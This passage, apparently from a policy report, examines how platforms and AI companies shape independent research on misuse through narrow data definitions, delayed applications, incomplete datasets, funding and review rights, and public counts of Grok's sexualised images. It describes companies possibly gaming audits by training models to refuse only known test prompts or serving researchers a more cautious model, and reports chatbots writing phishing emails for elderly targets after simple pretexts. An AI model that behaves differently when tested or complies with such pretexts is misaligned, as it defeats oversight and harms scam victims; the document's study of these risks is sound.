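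A fraud researcher would lose a lot under Booking.com and Amazon's definition, because a scammer's conversation with ChatGPT and an investigator's notes on why OpenAI closed the account are both text. Meta's position is easier to defend, since building every dataset researchers request could be very expensive. But it would also let a company avoid scrutiny by not recording data that might embarrass it.

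The companies made these arguments openly, so this was lobbying rather than gaming. Narrow definitions do more harm in the catalogues of data researchers can request. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to datasets and APIs they already offered. Zalando, an online clothes shop, also listed experiments on its users and documents about moderation, so a company can evidently describe such material if it wants to.

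Companies can interpret the phrase "publicly accessible" just as flexibly. Meta's research library includes only Instagram accounts with a minimum number of followers, and Meta has changed the minimum twice. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran a test account during the 2024 US election campaign and calculated how many of the posts Instagram recommended to it came from accounts below each minimum.

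| Minimum followers | When Meta applied it | Recommended posts from smaller accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 to November 2025 | 11.45% |
| 100 | Since November 2025 | 2.47% |

Bekavac and Mayer's main finding for Instagram is that researchers can get only about half of the posts users see. That figure matches the oldest rule for which accounts the library includes, and it comes from a single account used mostly to view political content. Meta has clearly improved access since then, but a scammer's new account may not have the 100 followers required. Posts from new accounts can also take four days to reach the library, and any that Meta removes before then never appear there.

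### Slow and shifting applications

The European Commission's decision against X describes in unusual detail how the company delayed researchers' applications. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that, for the first five months, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Its staff would ask for more information on one point and then reject the application on another. They sometimes took over a month to reply, but gave applicants two weeks to respond.

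X's treatment of researchers accounted for €40 million of its fine. The fine doesn't prove that X planned the delays, because only three employees handled applications, all part-time, and neglect could have produced the same backlog. But X had a commercial reason to refuse applications, since it sold equivalent access for $5,000 a month, and understaffing doesn't explain why its grounds for rejection kept changing.

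Other companies added conditions that the law does not require. *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* (Correia de Carvalho, 2024) reports that in 2024 Google accepted only researchers based in the EU, and TikTok asked for a summary of the relevant literature. *Enabling Research with Publicly Accessible Platform Data* (Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger, 2024) describes a case in which TikTok approved a researcher's project, then wrote that the project appeared to violate its terms without explaining how.

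De Vreese and Tromble (2026), in *Moving targets, moving politics*, see stalling by platforms as a sign that binding rules are starting to work. They may be right, but a company that expected no penalty would stall in much the same way.

### Incomplete datasets

The best-known faulty dataset came from Facebook. Through a research partnership called Social Science One, the company gave academics figures on how users interacted with web links. In September 2021, after some researchers had worked with the data for about two years, it admitted leaving out Americans with no detectable political leanings, about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the dataset didn't match a public report on Facebook's most popular posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*.

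Facebook called this a technical error, and the evidence supports that. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected data. The share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so the company is unlikely to have introduced it to mislead researchers.

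Even the corrected figure was nearly three times the 2.5% that Allen and colleagues estimated from a separate panel run by Nielsen, an audience research company. To protect privacy, Facebook had included only links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, which inflated the figure because people share fake news more readily than other links. This distortion didn't have to be intentional, and correcting the error didn't remove it.

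The gaps in TikTok's data are harder to explain. In *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues looked up about 260,000 videos from volunteers' viewing histories and found that about one in eight was public but missing from the API. Many of these were adverts or came from Canadian accounts, which TikTok excludes, but the team could not fully account for about 15,000 of them. The missing videos included one by TikTok's chief executive with more than 30 million views. TikTok would gain little by hiding that video from researchers, so a fault or a crude filter seems more likely than a cover-up.

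Deleted posts create a bias that matters especially for research on misuse. When Bekavac and Mayer rechecked their sample of TikTok posts after a few weeks, 23% were no longer available. TikTok also requires researchers to delete their copies of posts that disappear from the API. This protects people who change their minds about a post, but it removes evidence of scams that TikTok has caught.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are scams. Before a researcher collects them, the platform removes 600 of the scams, and 5,000 non-scam posts also disappear. She finds 400 scams among 94,400 posts, or about 0.4% instead of 1%. Better moderation leaves less fraud in her data, even if thousands of people saw the scams before the platform removed them.

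### Meta's searches for scam adverts

Internal documents give much stronger evidence of intent in a case involving Meta. Reuters (2025) reported in December that Japanese regulators had been searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of adverts on Facebook and Instagram, to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts they found. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". In the last four days of the effort, the staff found no scam adverts. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries.

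A Meta spokesman told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company also removed the adverts from its platforms. He argued that fewer scam adverts in the library meant fewer on the platform. That is true, but the two can fall by very different proportions. If a platform carries 10,000 scam adverts and the regulators' searches find 500, deleting those 500 makes the searches come back empty but reduces the number of scam adverts on the platform by only 5%. Meta's staff called what they were managing "prevalence perception", which suggests they understood the difference between what searches showed and how many scam adverts were running.

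An AI company could treat test prompts in the same way. If it knew which scripts a government institute used to test for fraud, it could train its model to refuse those scripts and little else. It could also recognise a researcher's account and connect it to a more cautious model than the public gets. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies only on an interface the company controls cannot detect such a switch, provided the false answers meet the required standard. The proof concerns tests for discrimination and assumes that the company knows what the auditor is measuring, but the same reasoning applies to tests for fraud.

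### People who pose as researchers

A fraudster who wants a model with fewer safeguards could invent a university post, impersonate a real academic, or enrol on a course to get a real university email address. The checks for trusted access, such as photo identification and a live selfie, would often expose a false name. They would be less effective against someone who enrolled under their own name, because confirming a person's identity doesn't show how they will use the model's answers.

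Offenders pose as researchers and testers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had got Claude to help with break-ins, partly by claiming to work for a security firm. The Russian operators OpenAI exposed in October 2026 invented a research centre. The hackers lied to the model and the Russian operators lied to the people they recruited, so neither case shows that someone fooled the staff who vet applicants. An impostor who did fool them would look like any other participant, and outsiders might never find out.

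A genuine researcher can be as dangerous as a fake one. The University of Cambridge academic in the Cambridge Analytica scandal would have passed a check of his university post, but he collected Facebook users' data through a quiz app and gave it to a political consultancy.

Respondents to the EU consultation raised other worries about applicants. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group, feared that police forces might become vetted researchers and use Article 40 for surveillance. CCIA Europe's *Feedback on the draft delegated act on data access for researchers* (2024) warned that bad actors might hack or intimidate researchers, and asked for companies to have a say in vetting. The risk of hacking is a good reason to keep data in a secure room, but a say in vetting would give companies another chance to delay their critics.

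Stricter vetting also excludes more honest researchers. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme and ten of them are fraudsters. One check admits 95% of the honest applicants and two fraudsters, while a stricter one admits 70% and one fraudster. The stricter check keeps out one more fraudster but also turns away about 250 more honest researchers. That would not be worthwhile to stop a fraudster from getting scam scripts, but it might be to stop one from getting help with pathogens.

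### False and selective flagging

People can abuse systems for reporting illegal content by flooding a platform with complaints about someone they dislike, in the hope that it will remove that person's posts without looking closely. Under Article 23 of the DSA, online platforms must warn people who frequently send clearly unfounded reports and, if they continue, stop processing their reports for a time. The platform must consider the number and share of a person's reports that were unfounded, how serious the consequences were and, if possible, what the person intended. This works against one person who sends 1,000 false reports, but not well against 1,000 people who send one each, because none of them does so frequently.

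A trusted flagger's mistakes can do more damage because platforms handle its reports first. Suppose an anti-fraud group sends 50,000 reports a year using software that is right 98% of the time. It would wrongly accuse 1,000 advertisers. The national coordinator could suspend the group, but that would also delay action on the 49,000 correct reports.

Neither rule catches a flagger whose reports are accurate but selective. A group that reports only the deepfakes that hurt its own party could have a perfect record for accuracy. It would not have to reveal this bias in its annual report, because the law does not require figures by political target. A researcher who relied on the group's reports might conclude that only its opponents made deepfakes. She could check by comparing the group's reports with those of a flagger with different political sympathies.

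### Contrived prompts and worst cases

Companies can fairly complain that some researchers game their own tests too. A tester who tries hundreds of elaborate prompts and publishes only the worst answers gives readers no idea how often the model fails. If a chatbot writes a usable scam script in 1% of attempts, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

That objection is a good reason not to treat the result as a failure rate, but the failure still matters. Fraudsters can also try 300 times, and a strange prompt that works reliably may spread among them. One success could be enough for someone seeking instructions to make a biological weapon. Researchers therefore need to state whether they are trying to defeat a safeguard or measuring how often ordinary requests get harmful answers.

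To answer the question about ordinary requests, a researcher should draw prompts at random from a defined collection and report every result. She could use requests for help with deception from WildChat, although few professional scammers are likely to have contributed. Mai and colleagues reported all their evaluation results, which answers the complaint that researchers pick the worst ones. But they wrote the prompts themselves, so a company could argue that real fraudsters make different requests.

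Pre-registration would prevent a researcher from changing the test after seeing the answers. Before she starts, she records her prompts, the number of attempts, how she will grade the answers and when she will stop. Researchers usually publish such a plan, but that would give the company time to prepare for her prompts. She could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan. Nobody can feasibly work out the plan from the code, but once she releases the plan, anyone can check that it produces the same code.

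### Checks that expose gaming

Comparing a company's data with independent data is the check with the best record. It exposed the errors in Facebook's and TikTok's data. The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) used it on a Facebook report that had listed sources such as UNICEF and ABC News as the most popular for information. The Markup's data suggested that sensationalist outlets did as well as many mainstream ones, and often better.

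The second source can contain some errors. In a simulation with census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation when they checked 127 of 750 queries against an independent source. But the auditor must estimate that source's error rate without the company's help. Otherwise the company could exaggerate the error rate and pass off its manipulation as errors in the source.

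A fraud researcher could check whether a company treats her research account differently by sending the same 200 scam prompts through it and through ordinary customer accounts at the same time. If she got usable answers to 10 prompts from the research account and 30 from the ordinary ones, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 comparisons. The company would then have to explain the gap, though the reason might be innocent, such as different filters for different products. Running this check would break the company's terms if they forbid testing through ordinary accounts.

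Collecting public data independently is becoming easier to defend legally. The Commission told X that its terms may not ban eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public posts with software). X has agreed to change those terms under a plan the Commission accepted in July 2026, and an independent auditor will check the result. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, want the auditor to compare what researchers receive with what users see, instead of just confirming that an application form exists. They note that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of DSA audits.

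Entrena-Serrano and colleagues set up a public dashboard that looked up ten known videos in TikTok's API every day. Over a month, most of the videos were consistently missing. This method is close to using planted test cases, which testers create themselves, but the team chose videos that already existed.

Researchers could plant cases of misuse to estimate how much a company misses. Suppose a researcher stages 50 scam conversations on ChatGPT and OpenAI's records show that it flagged 30. Its catch rate for scams like hers is then probably between 45% and 74%. She would need permission, because the conversations would break OpenAI's rules, but the staff who prepare the records must not know which accounts are hers. A regulator could arrange both the permission and the secrecy. She would also need a search of the full records, since a random sample of one conversation in 1,000 would probably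 include none of the 50.

Companies have only partly tried logging the access requests they refuse. Jaursch and colleagues found that some platforms published how many data requests they received and approved under a voluntary EU code on disinformation, while others did not. They also suggest a public database of research projects, which could help expose abusive applicants. For example, a university could object if it saw an entry from an impostor claiming to work there.

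A useful log would give the date of each application, every question the company asked and every reason it gave for refusing. If the company changed its reason for rejecting an applicant, the applicant could then prove it. The log should also include applications that are still open, because a company could otherwise keep its refusal rate at zero by never answering.

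## Who chooses the researchers, the questions and what is published

A company can give researchers complete, accurate data and still influence what the public learns from it. Suppose OpenAI gave a criminologist perfect records of people using ChatGPT to spot scams, but none of people using it to run them. Her paper could be accurate, and readers would still get a far too favorable impression of how people use ChatGPT. This is an example of capture, meaning influence by a company, funder or government over who studies misuse, what they ask or what they publish.

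Whoever selects the researchers, pays for the work, sets the research question or approves publication can capture the research. A company that gives up one of these controls loses little influence if it keeps another. For example, it has little need to edit a paper if it has already picked a sympathetic researcher and agreed on a harmless question.

| Route | Who selects the researchers | Who pays | Who settles the question | Who can hold back findings |
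|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited tests of a model before release | The company | Often the company | The company and the tester | The company |
| Queries of company records, as in Anthropic's pilot | The company | The company pays for the analysis | The researchers, within what the tool can do | The company, on agreed grounds |
| Uninvited testing under a safe harbour | Nobody, though registration may favour recognised institutions | The researcher's own funder | The researcher | Nobody, after a delay for repairs |
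| Non-public data under Article 40 | A national regulator | The researcher's own funder | The researcher, if the subject is a systemic risk in the EU | Nobody, but the paper can't reveal protected data |
| Designated bodies | A public authority | Varies | The body, within its official task | The body, or the government it belongs to |

Uninvited testing leaves researchers the most freedom, but it gives them no access to a company's records.

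### The Meta 2020 election studies

The best-documented example of these controls comes from social media. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began working with 17 academics to study how the two platforms affected that year's US presidential election.

Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University put the academic team together. The founders of Social Science One had recommended them to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes*. Social Science One was the partnership behind the faulty Facebook dataset.

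The academics proposed the questions and study designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the papers' content, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. This protected their reputation but limited their access, because Meta let only people on its payroll handle users' raw data. The academics checked the code instead, and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.

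The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, users who had agreed to take part saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by Facebook's algorithm. In another, Facebook removed reshared posts from participants' feeds. The algorithms had a large effect on what people saw, but changing them did not sway political attitudes, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), an announcement from Tucker's research centre. Removing reshared posts left people knowing less about politics.

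Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's appointed observer. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read internal emails and drafts. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the work was trustworthy but should not be a model for others, because the academics had only "independence by permission". Meta, however, credits the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence" in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

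Wagner's examples make his verdict more convincing than Meta's. The academics wanted to design changes to the feed that might reduce polarisation, but Meta would only allow tests of simpler changes, such as a chronological feed. One team asked for network data, showing who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He could not tell whether the episode was an example of this or a misunderstanding.

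Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and recommended finishing them first. There was a legitimate reason for this, because experiments are quicker to analyse. But the early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation, and the other papers came slowly. The project had planned 17 papers, and Tech Policy Press had listed six by December 2024, after the next presidential election.

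The academics had final say over the papers, but not over how Meta described them. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said the results added to evidence that the platforms' key features did not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed they did, and *Science* also disputed Clegg's interpretation. The academics did stop Meta from releasing the statement before the papers.

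### Emergency changes during the experiment

In September 2024, five social scientists published a letter in *Science* about the paper on Facebook's feed algorithm. According to Tech Policy Press, they pointed out that the paper had not accounted for temporary changes Meta made to the algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Meta introduced 63 such "break-glass" measures during the experiment.

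The changes matter because the ordinary feed was the experiment's point of comparison. Suppose that, in a normal month, 50 of every 1,000 posts in the ordinary feed are untrustworthy, compared with 40 in a feed ordered by time. If Meta's emergency measures then cut the ordinary feed's figure to 30, ordering posts by time would appear to increase exposure to untrustworthy posts by a third, when it would normally reduce exposure by a fifth.

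Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that a *Science* editorial said the emergency measures might have swayed the paper's conclusions. The best defence of the paper is that it correctly compared the time-ordered feed with the one Facebook was using at the time. Its numbers would then be right, but the general lesson drawn from them would still be wrong. The letter shows that a company's research partners need a record of everything the company changed during a study, as well as good data. It does not show that Meta hid the changes from the academics.

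An experiment on X in 2024, run without a partnership, reached a different result. The researchers used a browser extension to change how much anti-democratic and hostile political content 1,256 volunteers saw over ten days. Seeing more of it increased polarisation and seeing less reduced it, according to Science Media Centre España. This doesn't show that Meta's money explains the different results, because the platform, the year and the change to the feed were also different.

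Giglietto's *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* reports that the political scientist Kevin Munger draws a more radical lesson from the Meta project. Munger argues that platforms change too fast for academics to repeat such studies, so regulators should make companies measure and disclose their own effects. He is probably right about the speed, and AI models change even faster than news feeds. But if companies measure their own effects, somebody else will still have to check their measurements.

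### What a narrow right of review protects

In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, as in the Meta project, the company chose the teams, paid for the analysis and kept the raw data. Anthropic could review the teams' work on only four grounds, one of which covers information that could help people break its usage policies.

These limits protect conclusions well, because Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. Anthropic says it did not steer the teams' questions towards flattering results, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision about what data to share. Researchers are probably better placed to make that decision than a publicity department, but these researchers are still Anthropic employees.

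The limits do not protect researchers who are never invited. Anthropic could decline to invite a fraud researcher without using any of its review rights, and the published work would not show that she had been left out. Even if it invited her, it could hold back part of her work. Suppose she found that Claude helped with romance scams three times as often when the user claimed to be a novelist. Anthropic could use that finding to fix the safeguard, but publishing it would also show fraudsters how to get around it, so the company could fairly ask her to withhold it. A better contract would let her publish how often the safeguard failed while withholding only the wording that defeated it.

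### OpenAI's contracts with outside testers

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and can use their work for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval to publish. The company says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpt does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so it could apparently refuse approval for other reasons.

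The contract defines confidential information broadly, to include its own terms and anything a tester learns from a model that is still unreleased when she wants to publish. Suppose a tester finds that an early version writes usable scam material in 30% of attempts. OpenAI then improves the safeguards and releases a version that does so in 5%. The tester may be able to publish the second figure, but the first remains confidential because the early version is still unreleased. The public would then not learn how much the safeguards had improved, even though that result reflects well on OpenAI. One excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but by then the figure would be mainly of historical interest.

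OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or credits, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results, but testers may still worry about getting the next contract or, if they turn down payment, access to the next model.

OpenAI's review of METR's report on GPT-5 gives some evidence of how the company uses its right of approval. Sato, a member of METR's staff, wrote that the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato said that none of them affected the conclusions or the tone. This account is credible, since METR's reputation depends on it, but outsiders cannot compare the report with its unredacted version.

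OpenAI can also limit what outside researchers examine. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, for dangerous purposes. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI supplied the guidelines on which kinds were in scope. In August 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed to investigate how AI agents had behaved in an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Redwood took no payment, but the agreement excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the company had investigated it properly.

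METR later negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models but had no right to approve the public report. They could redact their own non-public information. Until a company approved the use of that information, it could also have withdrawn without METR telling the public.

If companies can withdraw silently, the published reports can be misleading as a group even if each one is accurate. Suppose METR assessed 20 companies and reached unfavourable conclusions about six. If three of those six withdrew, the public would see 17 assessments, three of them unfavourable. The share of unfavourable results would appear to be 18% instead of 30%.

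METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected which redactions it challenged. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but that need gave METR a reason to apply the standard more strictly to criticism than to praise.

### One regulator in Ireland

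Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a regulator chooses the researchers instead of the company, and in most cases that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If the Coimisiún interpreted "systemic risk" narrowly or had too few staff, researchers could not take their applications to a more willing regulator in another country.

Ireland also benefits from the jobs and taxes these companies bring, which gives its government a reason to keep them happy. There is no good evidence that this has influenced the regulator. The one refusal that applicants have described in detail was based on issues such as paperwork and data security, and a cautious regulator with no political motive could have made the same decision. But a regulator could also use exacting paperwork to protect companies, so it would help if the regulator published its reasons for each refusal. Applicants who go through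 their own country's coordinator at least have a second opinion on record.

### Visa bans and the charge of censorship

Governments can also put pressure on researchers directly. In December 2025 the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner responsible for digital affairs
- Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate
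- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who lead HateAid, a German non-profit
- Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index

The government acted under a policy introduced that May, which targets foreigners it considers responsible for suppressing speech that US law protects, according to Fortune (2025). PBS notes that the government used immigration law rather than sanctions or rules for platforms. Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025) reports that France and Germany called the bans intimidation.

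The bans affect AI research too, since Ahmed's group had tested ChatGPT's system for reporting illegal content. Ahmed also faced deportation and sued to prevent it. A federal judge dismissed the case on 8 September 2026, according to *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026). The judge said Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction. She extended an order protecting him from detention for another five business days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026) describes the threatened deportation as a response to his work on online safety.

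Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, accused the five of organising efforts to "coerce American platforms to punish American viewpoints they oppose". *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (Mitchell, 2025) includes a concession that their conduct may have been legal in their own countries.

The critics have a stronger case than Rubio's phrase "censorship-industrial complex" suggests. If a platform risks a large fine for leaving illegal posts up but a much smaller penalty for taking legal ones down, it has a reason to remove whatever an official flagger reports. If it applies the decision worldwide, Americans lose access to speech their constitution protects. Researchers may contribute to these removals by labelling opinions as disinformation, and a government that funds or appoints the researchers can get speech removed without ordering it.

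Breton replied that 90% of the European Parliament and all 27 member states had voted for the Act, according to NTD's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Former EU Commissioner, Activists Over Alleged Censorship*. The vote answers the claim that ideologues imposed the Act, but not the worry about lawful speech, because a large majority can also support censorship. A better reply is that trusted flaggers may report only illegal content, platforms can reject their reports, and coordinators can suspend flaggers who make too many mistakes. Vetted researchers under Article 40 get data but cannot remove content.

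Measuring how often flaggers get lawful posts removed would require the platforms' enforcement records, so critics of the flaggers have good reason to support researchers' access to those records. The charge also fits some kinds of misuse research much better than others. A study of covert political influence has to decide which political messages count as deceptive, whereas a romance scam expresses no viewpoint that needs protection.

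The visa bans are a form of capture, since a government is penalising people for the subjects they work on. The bans may deter others, especially foreign researchers who live in the United States or need to visit AI companies there. Nobody has measured how many have changed their plans.

### Intermediaries, pooled money and published standards

One remedy is to put an independent body between companies and researchers. Social Science One, which played this role, obtained data that academics could not have got alone. But it did not notice that the data left out half of Facebook's US users, and its founders' recommendations gave Meta a team drawn from people the company already dealt with. An intermediary for AI records would need the power to inspect the company's data, and should choose researchers through an open competition.

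Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts, so that a company could not shop around for the most lenient terms. People would have to wait before moving between a company and an auditor. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees company accountants in the United States, could withdraw accreditation. Many of the people behind these proposals work for organisations that assess AI, so they would gain from a larger market for audits but would also be subject to the restrictions.

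Pooled funding would make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess. A proposal in Tech Policy Press asks leading AI companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. If five companies contributed equally, one that disliked a report could withdraw only a fifth of the money. But the fund would do little for research that all five disliked, such as a comparison of how many scammers each of them misses. That research would need money from a levy or charities, awarded by someone outside the industry.

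SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, follows a published standard called AEF-1 that it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Under it, SecureBio controls its own methods and conclusions, discloses who paid, and says whether any redaction materially affects the result. Developers can point out confidential business information but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio has published its own report on GPT-5.5, so at least one evaluator with early access can publish separately from the developer.

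That is evidence that such terms can work, though not that they make findings more accurate. SecureBio is also describing its own conduct, and the terms will only really be tested when a developer objects to a damaging result. METR has gone from reports that needed a company's approval to one that did not, which is similar evidence. Both organisations have expertise the companies want, which gives them more bargaining power than a criminologist would have.

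An observer may be the remedy with the best record. Wagner's access let him report the refused network data and Meta's advice on the order of the papers, which readers could not have learned from the papers. An observer in the next round of Anthropic's programme could report which researchers it turned away, which questions changed during review and why staff removed particular results. This would cost far less than a new regulator. But observers can report only what they see and hear, and Wagner never found out what else Meta's researchers knew.

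## Which forms of access have produced usable findings

Researchers who choose their own questions and publish without anyone's approval still need evidence that answers those questions and that others can check and act on. The studies that have come closest to producing such evidence used public posts or ordinary customer accounts, which required no special agreement with the company.

### Three counts of Grok's images

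Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photos of real women and children, for example to put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. Researchers could therefore count this misuse directly, which they can't do with scam scripts written in private chats.

AI Forensics, a research group funded by charitable foundations, published the first count on 5 January 2026. For that report, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to classify 20,000 of Grok's images and checked 100 of them by hand. On 22 January, the New York Times published two larger counts, its own and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

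| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65%, or about 3 million over eleven days |

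Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The Times took this total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

Sampling error explains very little of the gap between 41% and 65%, because a random sample of 20,000 should be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. The definitions matter much more, since the Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while CCDH included men and children and treated swimwear as revealing. None of the three counts measures how many of the people pictured had objected or would have. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok appeared under somebody else's post, but that figure includes replies that ask Grok ordinary questions.

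CCDH used an OpenAI model to classify its sample. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, gives the model's F1 score as 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were correct with the share of real cases the model caught. Errors on that scale hardly affect the count of sexualised images, since most of the sample was sexualised. But they could easily distort the count of sexualised images of children, which made up only about one in 200 of the sample, so CCDH checked by hand every image the model had flagged as showing a child. This removed false positives but could not recover images the model had missed.

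The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. CCDH extrapolated from the sample to a total of 4.6 million images (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*) and estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 such images of children. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026) overstates the finding in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* by reporting "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and some sexualised images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

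X and xAI did not respond to the Times. On 8 January X limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying users, and the following week it said nobody could ask the Grok account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. The restrictions and the investigation came before the Times and CCDH published, so their counts can't have caused them. Bouchaud's count may have contributed, but victims and several governments were already complaining.

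Counting again after the restrictions may have been the most useful step. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that by 13 and 14 January the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had dropped from about half to below 10%. But Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit pictures. If users moved there, the fall on X overstates the fall in abuse, and only xAI's records could show how many did. AI Forensics also alerted French regulators and a trusted flagger to images that seemed to show minors.

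Old images were slower to disappear. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Regulators have taken much longer than the researchers. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator has used its formal powers to gather extensive information, but by 14 October it had only narrowed the case to illegal content. The European Commission's investigation was still undecided on 3 December. The Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) says a separate EU ban on AI tools that make such images took effect on 2 December. The counts may have strengthened the argument for the ban, but nobody has shown how much.

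Vergnolle also points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, although it is either part of X or a related system. This omission could leave Grok out of the catalogue of data that X publishes for researchers.

Counting public posts carries some legal risk too. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the Grok counts came out.

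### Phishing emails sent to older volunteers

Fraud leaves less public evidence, so researchers sometimes stage it. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (September 2025), reporters asked six chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the purpose was clear, but all six complied after mild persuasion or a simple pretext. The reporters chose nine of the most convincing emails, written by five of the chatbots. Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard University, then sent some of them to each of 108 older volunteers who had agreed to join a study about emails. Harvard's ethics committee had approved the plan, and anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining the study.

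In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 phishing emails to 108 volunteers, and 12 volunteers (about 11%) clicked. Because the sample is small, the true rate for similar volunteers could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

For comparison, Reuters mentions that clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent test scam emails to their own staff, and 5.8% of those emails succeeded. The comparable figure from Heiding's study is the 4.5% of emails that succeeded, rather than the 11% of volunteers who clicked. Even that comparison is loose, since office workers and retired volunteers get different emails and may react differently to them. The study had no group that received emails written by people, so it can't show whether chatbots made the volunteers more likely to click.

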